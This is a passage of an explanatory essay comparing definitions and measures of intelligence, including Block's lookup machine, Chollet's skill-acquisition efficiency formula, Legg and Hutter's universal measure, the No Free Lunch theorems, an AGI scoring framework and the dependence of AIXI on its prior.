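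Nobody could build this machine, because it would have to store too many conversations. If the questioner had only 1,000 sentences to choose from at each turn, a 30-turn conversation could go 10⁹⁰ ways, and physicists usually estimate that the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A real machine that converses well must therefore do something other than look up whole conversations. The example is still useful for testing what we mean by "intelligent".

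Block's example does not show that a system's past matters in itself. Suppose random marks on a tape, rather than programmers, had produced the machine's list of replies. Nobody's intelligence would have gone into the replies, but the machine would still only be looking them up, so Block would presumably still deny that it thinks. Now suppose a surgeon rearranged a beginner's brain to work exactly like a chess grandmaster's. The beginner would never have studied chess, but she would find her moves as a grandmaster does, and we would have no reason to deny that she was thinking. In both cases, what seems to matter is how the system works now.

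Block doesn't require a machine to work as we do, and he would accept Martians as intelligent even if their minds worked very differently from ours. He thinks his machine lacks a certain "richness" of information processing, perhaps the use of general principles for learning and solving problems, but he admits he can't say much more about what this richness is. Legg and Hutter mention a more definite proposal from David Dowe, who would require a machine to hold its knowledge in compressed form, which would rule out a giant table. They don't adopt this condition, because to them a machine's inner workings, and even its understanding, matter only if they measurably affect its performance.

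### A child who learns fast and an adult who knows more

Woodrow's definition of intelligence as the "capacity to acquire capacity" suggests that a child could be more intelligent than an adult. Legg and Hutter see arguments on both sides. A young child adapts quickly but makes mistakes, including in reasoning, that an adult would know to avoid. They conclude that the disagreement is about time scale, meaning whether we want someone to handle a task immediately, after a short time to learn it, or only eventually.

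Rankings can depend on when the comparison is made. An adult who solves more puzzles than a child in the first week may be behind after a month if only the child keeps improving. Similarly, the agent that spent 80 rounds exploring eventually overtook the one that settled early for a good reward.

Legg and Hutter think intelligence is the ability to adapt and learn as quickly as the problem allows. They reject judging it by immediate success, which may only reflect experience, or by success with unlimited time, because someone might then solve a hard problem by trying a vast number of answers.

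But time scale does not explain every difference between knowing and learning. Suppose two adults each solve the same puzzle in ten seconds, one by remembering the answer from last year and the other by working it out. Choosing a different time scale would not tell them apart. We would have to find out what they knew beforehand or give them puzzles that neither had seen.

The earliest version of IQ dealt with this problem crudely. The psychologist William Stern took the age at which a typical child would do as well on the test, divided it by the test-taker's real age, and multiplied by 100. A ten-year-old who did as well as a typical 12-year-old had an IQ of 120, while a 12-year-old with the same answers had an IQ of 100. This ratio resembles Chollet's formula, with age in place of experience. It never suited adults, because a woman who did as well at 40 as she had at 20 would have seen her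 IQ halve. Modern tests instead compare a child with others of the same age.

### An expert who has stopped learning

Suppose a harbour pilot, like the chess master in the earlier example, can no longer form lasting memories. She can still bring in ships she has never seen, so she is as intelligent a pilot as before under the good-decision definition. But if a storm moves a sandbank, someone will have to tell her about it every morning because she won't remember it from the day before.

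She gets almost no credit under the efficiency definition. With value and skill set to 1, Chollet's score is generalization difficulty (GD) divided by the sum of built-in knowledge (P) and experience (E). Like the thermostat, she scores about 0 for anything she can already do. She also scores 0 for anything she would need lasting memories to learn, because she never reaches the required skill.

We could start measuring in her childhood instead. She would then get credit for learning to pilot ships, but her score would describe the learner she was then. Anything that happened before the starting moment we choose affects the score only through what it left in the system. If two pilots had identical brains today and then had the same lessons, their scores measured from today would be the same, even if one had trained for two years and the other for twenty.

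The formula may not distinguish Aunt Bertha from the machine that copies her replies, either. The machine could even seem to learn, because in some of the listed conversations the questioner teaches it a new game. Its programmers supplied every reply, but that may not put its score far below hers, because someone with full access to Bertha's brain could in principle work out the whole list by calculating how she would respond to every possible conversation. The list therefore holds hardly any information that her brain does not. The formula measures only information, so it doesn't capture Block's objection, which is about how the machine uses that information.

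### Crediting the process instead of the product

Chollet attributes intelligence to the process that produces a skill, not to the skill itself. He says that if an engineer works out how to solve a particular IQ question and writes the method as a program, the only intelligence involved is the engineer's. He compares the program to the ink and paper used to write down a proof.

Chollet uses this distinction to explain what the writer Pamela McCorduck called the "AI effect". Whenever a computer did something impressive, such as play good checkers, critics would say "that's not thinking". McCorduck suspected them of changing their standard for thinking each time a computer met it. Chollet replies that people confuse the process with its product because the two occur together in humans. In 1973 the psychologist Allen Newell listed planning, reasoning and several kinds of learning among the abilities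 that chess involves. People use these abilities to play chess, but Deep Blue won without most of them, and researchers learned little about human thought by building it.

The comparison with ink and paper suits Block's conversation machine better than it suits Deep Blue, because a programmer wrote every reply that Block's machine gives. Apart from some prepared openings, Deep Blue found its moves by searching through positions that no person had examined, and its programmers could not have beaten Kasparov themselves.

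Block says a machine would have its own intelligence if its makers gave it mechanisms for learning and solving problems, just as our intelligence is our own even though our parents did a great deal to produce it. Deep Blue didn't learn as it played, but it did solve problems. Chollet could answer that its programmers could write many other programs, while Deep Blue could only play chess. That is a good reason to call the programmers more intelligent in general, but it doesn't show that they deserve all the credit for Deep Blue's moves.

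### Evolution and inborn abilities

Human minds are also the product of a process, evolution. Chollet grants that evolution, like a market or a company, adapts and achieves goals well enough to meet widely accepted definitions of intelligence. He thinks the only reason we don't call evolution intelligent is that it isn't enough like us. But he doesn't credit it with everything people do, because they acquire most of their skills and knowledge during their lives.

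He still has to decide which inborn features count as built-in knowledge. He treats inborn ways of learning, including assumptions about cause and effect, as part of intelligence itself, so a test shouldn't count them against anyone. But he thinks a test should take account of inborn knowledge about objects or small numbers. He admits that the boundary is fluid, and that the brain mechanisms that help us find our way around, for example, could be classed as either ways of learning or knowledge.

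Suppose a girl is learning her way around a town, and the shortest adequate solution takes 1,000 bits. Her inborn sense of direction supplies 400, walking around supplies another 400, and she works out the last 200. If the inborn bits count as knowledge, P is 0.4, E is 0.4 and GD is 0.2, so her score is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. If we treat them as part of her ability to learn, P is 0 and GD is 0.6, because they count among the bits she worked out. Her score is then 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, six times as high. Chollet's formula gives the lower figure because it calculates P from the whole starting system, including the way it learns, so the formula doesn't follow his own advice about inborn ways of learning.

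### Where a trained language model begins

A language model starts as a network of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, an algorithm adjusts these numbers until the network is good at predicting the next word in a vast collection of text. After further training, people use the model, usually without changing the numbers again.

When a procedure trains a network to play one game, Chollet counts the procedure as the intelligent system and the network as its skill program. If we treat language models the same way, the model has skill, and only the procedure that trained it can be intelligent. But a trained model can also learn a new task from examples in a user's prompt. We could call this part of its skill, since Chollet allows a skill program some working memory, or we could treat the model as a learner that acquires a new skill from the examples.

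Suppose a user teaches a model a new word game whose shortest adequate solution is 1,000 bits long. Pretraining supplied 600 of those bits, the user's examples supply 200, and the model works out the last 200 itself.

| System | How we count pretraining | P | E | GD | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished model | Built-in knowledge | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Procedure that learns each fact the first time | Experience | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
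| Procedure that needs ten passes | Experience | 0 | 3.5 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Finished model | Not at all | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |

If the procedure learns each relevant fact the first time, P and E add up to 0.8 whether we count pretraining as built-in knowledge or as experience. The choice matters when the procedure learns slowly. Suppose it meets all 600 bits in each of ten passes but learns only 60 new ones each time. It lacks 600 bits before the first pass, 540 before the second and 60 before the last. These add up to 3,300 bits, so E is 3.5 once we include the user's examples. Leaving pretraining out therefore makes the model look like a far better learner than it is.

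Where to start measuring how efficiently a model acquires skills depends on the question. A company that wants to know how easily a model will learn its office procedures should start with the finished model, while a researcher comparing training methods should start before pretraining.

The same choice arises with people. A woman's schooling counts as built-in knowledge if we start measuring today, and as experience if we start at her birth. For simplicity, Chollet assumes that a learner begins each new task with only its original built-in knowledge. No adult can do this, so his formula needs to be extended before it fits people. He says it could cover learning over a lifetime.

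### The case for measuring present ability

Suppose two sisters are equally good at learning languages, and both begin Portuguese, but only one already speaks Spanish. For the sister without Spanish, P is 0.1, E is 0.6 and GD is 0.3, so she scores 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Spanish gives the other sister half of the solution in advance, made up of 0.4 that she would otherwise have got from lessons and 0.1 that she would have had to work out. Her P is 0.6, her E is 0.2 and her GD is 0.2, so she scores 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. She needs a third of the experience her sister needs, but scores lower because she knew more at the start.

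The lower score is misleading if we want to predict who will speak Portuguese first, because her Spanish is an advantage however she learned it. Chollet partly agrees. He says it is perfectly appropriate to measure performance on a task if we only want a system to handle that task exactly as specified. He objects to using the result as evidence that the system could handle tasks its makers had not planned for.

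How a skill was acquired can be useful evidence about performance on other tasks. If Tom passed his exam by memorizing past papers, we should expect him to struggle with unfamiliar questions. But if we can give him some unfamiliar questions, his answers will be better evidence than how he studied. The history is therefore most useful when we can't run such a test.

### Comparing AI systems with an educated adult

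*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) measures a system's abilities without regard to how it acquired them. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", where versatility is breadth and proficiency is how well the system does in each area. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), *Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues, 2023) also separates breadth from proficiency.

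Hendrycks and colleagues take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analysing how people's results on many different mental tests go together. They chose ten broad abilities, worth 10 percentage points each, and adapted tests for people to AI systems. A question about general knowledge asks for the Big Five personality traits. A test of long-term memory storage asks how the user's draft novel, which the system read the day before, ended. They gave these scores to two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

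| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The totals are correct, though *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) reports 58% for GPT-5. Newer models have since replaced both, so the scores are little guide to what AI can do now. Hendrycks and colleagues specify kinds of task instead of a fixed set of questions, and people can assess the answers by hand. That makes it harder to prepare a system for the exact questions, but two assessors may give different scores.

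GPT-5 got 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, which people mostly acquire through education. It got only 28 of the other 70 points. Chollet would leave abilities such as reading and writing out of a test of general intelligence because he considers them hard to distinguish from skills. He thinks a system that learns efficiently should be able to acquire them anyway.

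The measure includes some learning. It tests long-term memory storage and gives one percentage point for working out an unstated card-sorting rule from being told only "right" or "wrong". Neither model earned that point. But learning has a small effect on the total. If the harbour pilot matched an educated adult in everything except storing new memories, she would score 90%, compared with about zero on Chollet's formula. She would still fall short of Hendrycks and colleagues' standard for AGI, which is 100%.

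Tests designed for people can also mislead us when we give them to machines. Legg and Hutter point out that IQ tests assume the person taking them has more than a collection of special methods for IQ questions. A computer could have only those methods and still get a respectable score while being nearly useless at anything else. Hendrycks and colleagues reduce this risk by testing many narrow abilities, but it remains if developers train a system on the same kinds of task. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises the further question of whether a system qualifies if it shows its abilities only when prompted.

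### If "intelligence" covers two properties

Some older definitions include both present ability and the ability to learn. In Legg and Hutter's collection, the psychologist S. S. Colvin calls people intelligent insofar as they have learned, or can learn, to adjust to their environment. V. A. C. Henmon's definition is "the capacity for knowledge, and knowledge possessed". Legg and Hutter object that a library possesses a great deal of knowledge, so Henmon's definition must also require that the system can use what it knows.

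If "intelligence" covers both making good decisions and acquiring skills efficiently, we can measure each without deciding which deserves the name. Both are abilities a system has now, just as a person who could learn Portuguese next year has the ability to learn it today. We don't need to know where either ability came from, except as evidence or to decide who deserves credit. For example, the person who thought of a pun deserves credit for it even if a machine delivers it perfectly.

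If we keep the two measures separate, we can't always say which of two systems is more intelligent. The harbour pilot is better at the job today, but a promising trainee is better at learning. A harbour master who needs someone for tonight should choose the pilot. If he is hiring for the next ten years, his choice should depend on how long the trainee will take to catch up and how often the sandbanks move.

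## Whether intelligence must be relative to a range of tasks

The harbour master can choose between the pilot and the trainee because he knows which tasks matter to him. Someone who asks which of two systems is more intelligent overall has no particular job in mind, but she still has to count some tasks more than others. The No Free Lunch theorems show that if every possible task counts equally, no way of learning is better than any other.

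### Two kinds of berry and four possible rules

Suppose an island has red berries and blue berries, and each kind is either safe or poisonous. That allows four possible rules. A learner finds out about the red berries and then has to guess whether the blue ones are safe. Here is how three simple learners do under each rule:

| Red safe? | Blue safe? | Guesses "same as red" | Guesses "opposite of red" | Always guesses "safe" |
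|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Yes | No | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| No | Yes | Wrong | Right | Right |
| No | No | Right | Wrong | Wrong |

Each learner is right under two of the four rules, and a cleverer learner could not do better. Once a learner knows about the red berries, two rules still fit the evidence. They differ only about the blue berries, so any guess about those is right under one rule and wrong under the other.

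More experience doesn't help. If there were 20 kinds of berry and she had found 19 of them safe, two rules would still fit, one in which the twentieth is safe and one in which it isn't. If both rules are given equal weight, she would again be right half the time.

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, explains the general result for learning, which he first published in the 1990s. It covers only inputs the learner has not seen, because memory is enough for the rest. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a similar result for search. For example, a search method might look for the highest point in a landscape by measuring the height at one place after another. Averaged over every possible landscape, methods that head uphill, head downhill or choose places at random all do equally well. In most of these landscapes,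 the height at one place is no guide to the height next to it.

Wolpert also imagines two scientists who test the same learning methods on data they have held back. One then uses the method that did best, and the other uses the one that did worst. Their predictions are equally good when averaged over all possible problems. Hardly anyone would copy the second scientist, so in practice we treat some problems as more likely or more important than others. Wolpert adds that nobody has yet stated this assumption formally.

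### Why equal weight matters

The tie on the island depends on giving the four rules equal weight. Suppose instead that each of the two rules that treat both colours alike gets a weight of 3/8, and each of the other two gets 1/8. Then the learner who guesses "same as red" is right three quarters of the time, and the one who guesses "opposite of red" is right a quarter of the time. The one who always guesses "safe" is still right half the time.

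Unequal weights don't always make one learner better than another, however. If the two rules on which red berries are safe get 3/8 each and the other two get 1/8 each, every learner again scores one half, because knowing about red still gives no information about blue. Wolpert makes the same point about the real world. To show that one method is better than another, we need to know that the weights favour the problems it is good at, not just that they are unequal.

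Legg and Hutter's extra weight on simple environments favours learners that expect simple patterns, such as "all berries are safe", to hold. Wolpert accepts that methods perform differently under such weights. In reply to a later paper by Hutter and Tor Lattimore, he says only that the preference for short programs is an added assumption, which the theorems allow.

The efficiency definition needs unequal weights too. If all possible rules counted equally, no learner could reliably become highly skilled on new inputs, however much experience it had, so no learner would be efficient. Chollet takes the central lesson of the theorems to be that a system has to make assumptions about data to learn from it.

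Any ranking of learners is therefore relative to a range of tasks, but the theorems don't determine which range to use. Legg and Hutter use the widest range they can define, while Chollet argues for the range of tasks that people can do.

### Chollet's case for the human range

Chollet doesn't think the theorems alone settle the matter, because our universe doesn't contain an equal mixture of all possible problems. Its physical laws make some kinds much more common than others. A single form of intelligence might therefore suit every task that could arise here, but Chollet argues that human intelligence isn't an example, because human ability is specialized.

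Chollet's best evidence comes from puzzles about routes. When people look for the shortest route through a small number of points on a page, they find one that is close to the shortest possible, and the time they take grows roughly in proportion to the number of points. When they look for the longest route instead, they do much worse, and are even beaten by the simple rule of always going next to the farthest unvisited point. Both puzzles have the same possible routes, so the number of options can't explain the difference. Chollet argues that people do better on the first puzzle because it resembles finding our way around, which evolution equipped us to do.

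Chollet gives other examples. People are very good at fitting flat shapes together, much worse with solid ones, and effectively unable to do it in four dimensions. They struggle to multiply ten-digit numbers or to plan more than a few years ahead. Groups of people and people with tools can do more, but he thinks this extends the human range only gradually.

Chollet compares intelligence to physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim and climb well, so it makes sense to call someone generally fit. Human bodies can also do many things that evolution never prepared them for, such as playing basketball or climbing Everest. But even a very fit person would die on the surface of Venus. General fitness covers only the sorts of things human bodies can do, and he thinks general intelligence is limited in the same way.

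This evidence shows that people are better at some tasks than others, which is compatible with a universal scale on which they get a middling score. Chollet also has a practical reason for using the human range, which is that he thinks it is the only range we can meaningfully assess at present. Legg and Veness's test with random programs gives him some support. Many of its environments were trivial, and many of the others made no sense to the people who ran it, so a high score on it is hard to interpret.

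### The case against a human-centred scale

Legg and Hutter want to compare people with dogs, flies, robots and programs that have no body. An IQ score is no use for this because it compares a person with a group. If we scored machines the same way, a machine's IQ would fall whenever someone built better ones, even though the machine had not changed.

Using a different test for each kind of system works for children and adults, who are fairly similar, but it gives no way to compare a robot with a fly. Using human tests for every system also fails, because some include memory and arithmetic, which people once regarded as hallmarks of intelligence but which are now trivial for a machine.

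Tests of animal intelligence can favour the species that designs them. Rats learn some relationships much more easily by smell than through their other senses. Suppose food is always in one of two boxes, and the box with food is marked by a particular colour or a particular smell. A person might learn faster than a rat when the mark is a colour, but more slowly when it is a smell. Human testers, who rely on sight, could easily test only colours and conclude that rats learn slowly. A rat may also fail because it hasn't worked out what the tester wants, which is hard to distinguish from being unable to do the task.

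Tests of animal intelligence are also difficult to check against an outside measure. Psychologists can see whether a child's IQ predicts success at school, but there is no equivalent measure for rats. Legg and Hutter point out that if we used survival or number of offspring, bacteria might count as the most intelligent life on Earth.

According to Chollet, Hernández-Orallo's universal psychometrics shares Legg and Hutter's aim of putting every kind of intelligence on one absolute scale without taking people as the standard. Chollet rejects both projects, but one of his observations supports their aim. He says that people have often failed to recognize intelligence in other cultures and in animals such as octopuses and dolphins, and notice it mainly when they see something familiar, such as language or tool use. A scale built around human tasks would preserve this bias.

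The two approaches give the longest-route puzzle very different weights. A program for it can be almost as short as one for the shortest-route puzzle, so the two should count about equally on Legg and Hutter's scale. A scale based on what matters to people would give the longest route almost no weight, because hardly anyone needs to find it. Leaving it out makes sense if we want to know how useful a system will be to us. But if we want to know whether human intelligence is general, we assume the answer by leaving out the tasks that people do badly.

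A universal scale doesn't completely remove the tester's influence, though. In Legg and Hutter's model, an observation is just a symbol. To test a real rat, the tester has to turn the symbols into smells or colours. The formula doesn't determine which, and the rat will score higher with smells.

### Measuring adaptation without the human standard

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, keep Chollet's emphasis on learning but reject his advice to measure progress against people. Gangloff and Hůla (2026), in *Knowledge Transfer Between Simple Discrete Worlds*, cite Goldfeder and Wyder's paper as a proposal to measure skill acquisition without using human cognition as the reference point.

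Goldfeder and colleagues agree with Chollet that human ability is specialized. Many people regard Magnus Carlsen, one of their examples, as the greatest chess player ever, but he plays far below the level of the best programs. They conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards. This is a fair point about skill, but they propose to measure intelligence by how quickly a system acquires new skills. A program that beats Carlsen may have needed far more practice than he did, or, like Deep Blue, it may not learn as it plays.

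Goldfeder and colleagues set AI research the goal of "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system has it if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task that humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. This scope extends beyond human abilities but still depends on people, because human performance is the level to beat and someone has to decide which of the other tasks are useful. Goldfeder and colleagues mention economic value and agreement within society as possible tests of usefulness, but leave the choice to others. Both tests depend on what people want, so a bat's ability to find its way by echoes would count only if we had a use for it.

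A measure of learning speed also gives a machine a higher score for processing its examples quickly, however many it needs. Chollet avoided this by measuring information instead of time.

Goldfeder and colleagues reject Legg and Hutter's definition as infeasible, citing the No Free Lunch theorem. They argue that a system with limited energy would have almost none to spend on each of infinitely many tasks. But Legg and Hutter give most of the weight to relatively simple tasks, so a system can score well by adapting to those. Their definition is also a scale rather than a requirement to do well at every task, so it can rank systems that never come close to the maximum.

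Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, thinks the claim that human intelligence isn't general confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk has agreed with him. In Hassabis's view, brains are general because they could learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time, memory and attention, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

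Under the efficiency definition, their answer is better. Someone with unlimited paper and time could carry out any computer program by hand. But if she needed a billion examples to learn a task, eventually learning it would show very little intelligence under this definition. Hassabis's argument covers what a brain could learn in principle, but not how much experience it would need, which is what the definition depends on.

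### How a chosen scope can distort a ranking

If heating the cold room is the only task in the scope, the thermostat ranks first by performance, but it and the person both score about zero by efficiency. Under Chollet's formula, a machine therefore doesn't score highly just because the scope contains only the task it was made to do, but such a narrow scope gives no efficiency ranking.

Measuring intelligence over a wider range of tasks can give a misleading result. Suppose Iris and Omar are learning tunes and routes. For each task, the shortest adequate solution is 1,000 bits long. Both learners start with 200 of those bits, the lesson contains another 300, and they work out the remaining 500 themselves. As fractions of the solution's length, built-in knowledge is 0.2 and generalization difficulty is 0.5.

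Iris remembers a tune the first time she hears it, so her experience is 0.3 and she scores 0.5/0.5, or 1. She takes in only 100 bits of a route per lesson, so she needs three lessons. She lacks 300 bits before the first, 200 before the second and 100 before the third, which makes her experience 0.6 and her score 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63. Omar learns routes the way Iris learns tunes, and tunes the way she learns routes, so he scores 1 on routes and about 0.63 on tunes.

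| Scope | Iris | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Three tunes and one route | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| Two tunes and two routes | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| One tune and three routes | 0.72 | 0.91 |

Both learners have the same amount of built-in knowledge and get fair lessons, but whoever chooses the tasks can put either of them first. The formula doesn't correct for a scope that suits the way one system learns. Every row of the table is fine as long as the scope is stated, but it would be misleading to report the first row as proof that Iris is the better learner in general.

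Gangloff and Hůla's experiments provide a real example. They trained small neural networks to complete six-by-six number grids similar to Sudoku, with a few extra rules that varied from puzzle to puzzle. Some networks received a symbolic description of the rules, and others received two solved grids from which to infer them. The test puzzles each included a rule that had not appeared in training. There were three kinds of new rule. A shift rule makes one row or column match another after adding a fixed amount to each number, a uniqueness rule forbids repeats within a region, and a parity rule allows only odd or only even numbers on a diagonal. With varied training, the networks solved these percentages of the puzzles:

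| New rule | Given a description | Given examples |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | 98.3 | 96.8 |
| Uniqueness | 83.8 | 79.6 |
| Parity | 51.2 | 69.6 |
| Average of all three | 77.8 | 82.0 |
| Average without parity | 91.1 | 88.2 |

The networks given examples are ahead overall, but only because of the parity rules. Without those rules, the order reverses. It also reverses if each rule counts equally, instead of each kind of rule, because 32 of the 49 extra rules that Gangloff and Hůla used are shift rules and only 4 are parity rules. The networks given descriptions then lead by less than a percentage point.

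These figures measure skill after training, not efficiency in Chollet's sense, but any average over tasks can change in the same way. Gangloff and Hůla designed their puzzles to be less human-centred than Chollet's visual puzzles, which rely on human habits of seeing. But they chose rules that resemble familiar variants of Sudoku, so their range of puzzles also reflects human taste.

Testers can limit the distortion by fixing the scope before they see results and by publishing the score for each task. The separate scores also show whether the choice of weights matters. If Iris learned both tunes and routes more efficiently than Omar, she would rank first however the two were weighted.

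No system can lead throughout a range that includes all possible rules, because the No Free Lunch theorem rules it out. On the island, any learner that beats "same as red" under one rule must lose to it under another. Over a narrower range, one system can lead throughout. Measured by performance, the thermostat and the person each win with one wiring of the cold room, so their ranking depends on how the tasks are weighted. Measured by efficiency, the person ties with the thermostat in the room as its maker wired it and beats it when the test begins with the power off. She therefore ranks first whenever the second task has any weight.

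## Whether intelligence must be relative to priors

In the cold room, whether the thermostat or the person ranks higher depends on the probability given to each wiring. If the original wiring has probability p, the thermostat's expected score is 9p, because it scores 9 with that wiring and 0 with the other. The person scores 7 either way, so the thermostat ranks higher only when p is above 7/9, or about 0.78.

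Here p is a weighting prior. The rule the maker put into the thermostat is built-in knowledge and does not depend on p.

Some rankings don't depend on p. The self-correcting thermostat scores 9 and 8, so its expected score is 8 + p, which is higher than the person's 7 for every p.

A heating company could get p from a survey. If 19 houses in 20 have the original wiring, p is 0.95 and the original thermostat's expected score is 8.55. The good-decision definition also needs a probability like this when the wiring is uncertain, because we can't work out a choice's expected result without one. Legg and Hutter's measure covers every computable environment, including those nobody has encountered, so they can't use a survey and use program lengths instead.

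### How two bits can reverse a ranking

Suppose the shortest program for each wiring is 20 bits long on one reference machine. The two wirings have equal weight, so p is 0.5 and the person leads by 7 to 4.5. A second machine happens to have a short instruction for the original wiring, which cuts that program to 18 bits. The original wiring has four times the weight of the other, so p is 0.8 and the thermostat leads by 7.2 to 7.

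Switching machines can change program lengths only by a limited amount, here at most two bits. But a two-bit difference changes a weight by a factor of four whether the program is 20 bits long or a million, and a 20-bit difference changes it by a factor of about a million. The ranking can change because the switch affects some programs' lengths differently from others. If it made every program longer by the same amount, all the weights would shrink by the same factor and the ranking would stay the same.

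The choice of machine matters less for pure prediction. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, explain that someone who uses these weights to predict a sequence makes only a limited number of extra mistakes after switching machines. A predictor sees the right answer after every guess, so it eventually corrects a bad starting belief. But an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, and it may never learn what the others would have done. Leike and Hutter prove that no such limit holds for Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI.

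### A machine with a favourite environment

Seven years earlier, Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, warned that Legg and Hutter's measure needs some restriction on the reference machine. He describes a universal machine that runs one chosen environment when its program is the single digit 1. The program for any other environment starts with a string of zeros. The chosen environment has a one-bit program, so its weight is 1/2. If the string is ten zeros long, all the other environments together weigh less than 1/1,000. Every agent's score is then almost exactly half its reward in the chosen environment.

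Suppose the favourite environment is chess, and Deep Blue earns 0.9 there. Its total score is then at least 0.45. The simple table-based learner, which Legg and Hutter rank above Deep Blue, would earn almost nothing at chess and could add less than 0.001 from everything else. The same formula therefore reverses their ranking.

Even AIXI doesn't always get the highest score. Hibbard describes an environment containing a table of everything AIXI might do in its first few steps. The environment gives AIXI no reward for those steps and gives a rival the full reward. The rival can outscore AIXI if most of the reward comes early and the machine that sets the measure's weights gives this environment the most weight. This doesn't contradict the theorem that AIXI gets the highest possible score, because the theorem assumes that AIXI's prior and the measure's weights come from the same machine.

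On every machine, a finite number of environments determines all but a small fraction of the score, because the weights can't add up to more than 1. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* illustrates this with its boundary of 100 bits. That figure can't hold for every machine, since a machine that needed 200 extra bits for every program would have no environments below 100 bits. But the worry about concentrated weight doesn't depend on the figure. As Hibbard notes, a few lucky early choices in very simple environments can count for more than good choices in very difficult ones.

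Hibbard also questions whether simple environments deserve the most weight. A scientist should prefer a short explanation, but the programs in an intelligence measure are test questions, and longer programs are harder questions. Because there are infinitely many environments, the weights have to shrink eventually. He avoids this by allowing only finite environments between a lower and an upper size. The lower limit stops a few tiny environments from dominating the measure, and the upper limit makes it possible to give complex environments more weight than simple ones.

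Limiting the size of environments is not enough by itself to make a measure useful. Hibbard proves that if all environments of the same size count equally and none ever returns to an earlier state, every agent gets the same score, much as in the No Free Lunch theorems. A useful measure has to favour environments whose past helps predict their future.

### How a bad prior misleads the ideal agent

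AIXI's starting beliefs are the weights that a reference machine assigns to possible environments, so an odd choice of machine can make them strange. Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic prior" from any policy (a rule for what to do in every situation) that a computer could follow. The prior puts most of its weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it, an outcome they call hell.

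Suppose the policy is to leave the buttons alone in a cool room, where doing nothing earns a fifth of the possible reward. AIXI assigns 99% probability to the environment with the threat and 1% to its ordinary beliefs. It expects a reward of 0.2 from doing nothing and at most 0.01 from pressing a button, so it does nothing. It never discovers that the threat is empty, because both sets of beliefs predict the same observations until it presses a button. It will depart from the policy only if the policy's expected reward falls to about 0.01 or less.

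This can make AIXI worse than an agent that guesses at random. In a game that gives a point for each correctly predicted binary digit, a policy that gets every third digit right averages 1/3 of a point per digit. AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior also averages 1/3, while random guessing averages 1/2. The prior has this effect only because AIXI takes later rewards into account. If it maximized only the next reward, it would predict well.

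Leike and Hutter also describe an indifference prior, for an agent that cares about only a fixed number of steps. The prior comes from a machine on which every program starts with one extra bit for each step, and that bit determines whether the machine swaps the agent's two possible actions at that step. All combinations of swaps have equal weight, so on average no action is better than any other, and every policy is optimal. They regard this machine as unnatural, partly because even its shortest program must have more bits than the agent's lifetime has steps.

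These constructions imply that AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a version of Legg and Hutter's measure that uses an ordinary machine. An ordinary AIXI can score close to 0 on a version that gives nearly all the weight to an environment where the first action it takes leads to hell and any other first action leads to full reward. Any policy that a computer can follow, including doing nothing, scores close to the maximum on some machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

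Hutter helped to invent the measure that he and Leike criticise, and they still think AIXI may serve as a gold standard for AI if we treat it as relative to a machine. The word "entirely" is a little strong, because in each proof they choose the policy first and then build a machine to favour or ruin it. The proofs show that there is no mathematical limit on how far two measures can disagree, but two people who each chose a machine without knowing which policies were being compared might not disagree much.

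### Whether Occam's razor can justify the weights

Legg and Hutter defend their weights with Occam's razor. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski object that "simplicity" is vague and that people mean very different things by it. They also know of no serious reason to believe that simpler environments are more likely to be real. Simple and complex things coexist throughout nature. Particles make up molecules and planets, and cells make up plants and animals.

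They don't deny that simplicity is useful in machine learning. But they point to recent work by Sterkenburg, who defends a preference for simple hypotheses without assuming that the truth is simple. A person who has lost her keys might sensibly search the smallest room first because it takes the least time, even if the keys are no more likely to be there. In the same way, a learner can have a good reason to try simple hypotheses first without having a reason to treat simple environments as more probable.

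Program length answers the complaint about vagueness, because it measures simplicity exactly once someone has fixed the reference machine. But people who disagree about what counts as simple could also disagree about which machine to choose. The second complaint is harder to answer. Legg and Hutter could say that their weights express what we mean by intelligence and are not a forecast about the world. That would be consistent, but it would make the weights a choice about what to value.

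Decision theory offers a way to compare choices without probabilities. If one option does at least as well as another in every possible situation and better in some, we can reject the other. The self-correcting thermostat beats the original by this test because they tie at 9 in one situation and it wins 8 to 0 in the other. Leike and Hutter prove that when the situations include all computable environments, the test can't reject any agent. For any agent and any rival, some computable environment gives full reward for the agent's choice at a point where they differ and nothing for the rival's.

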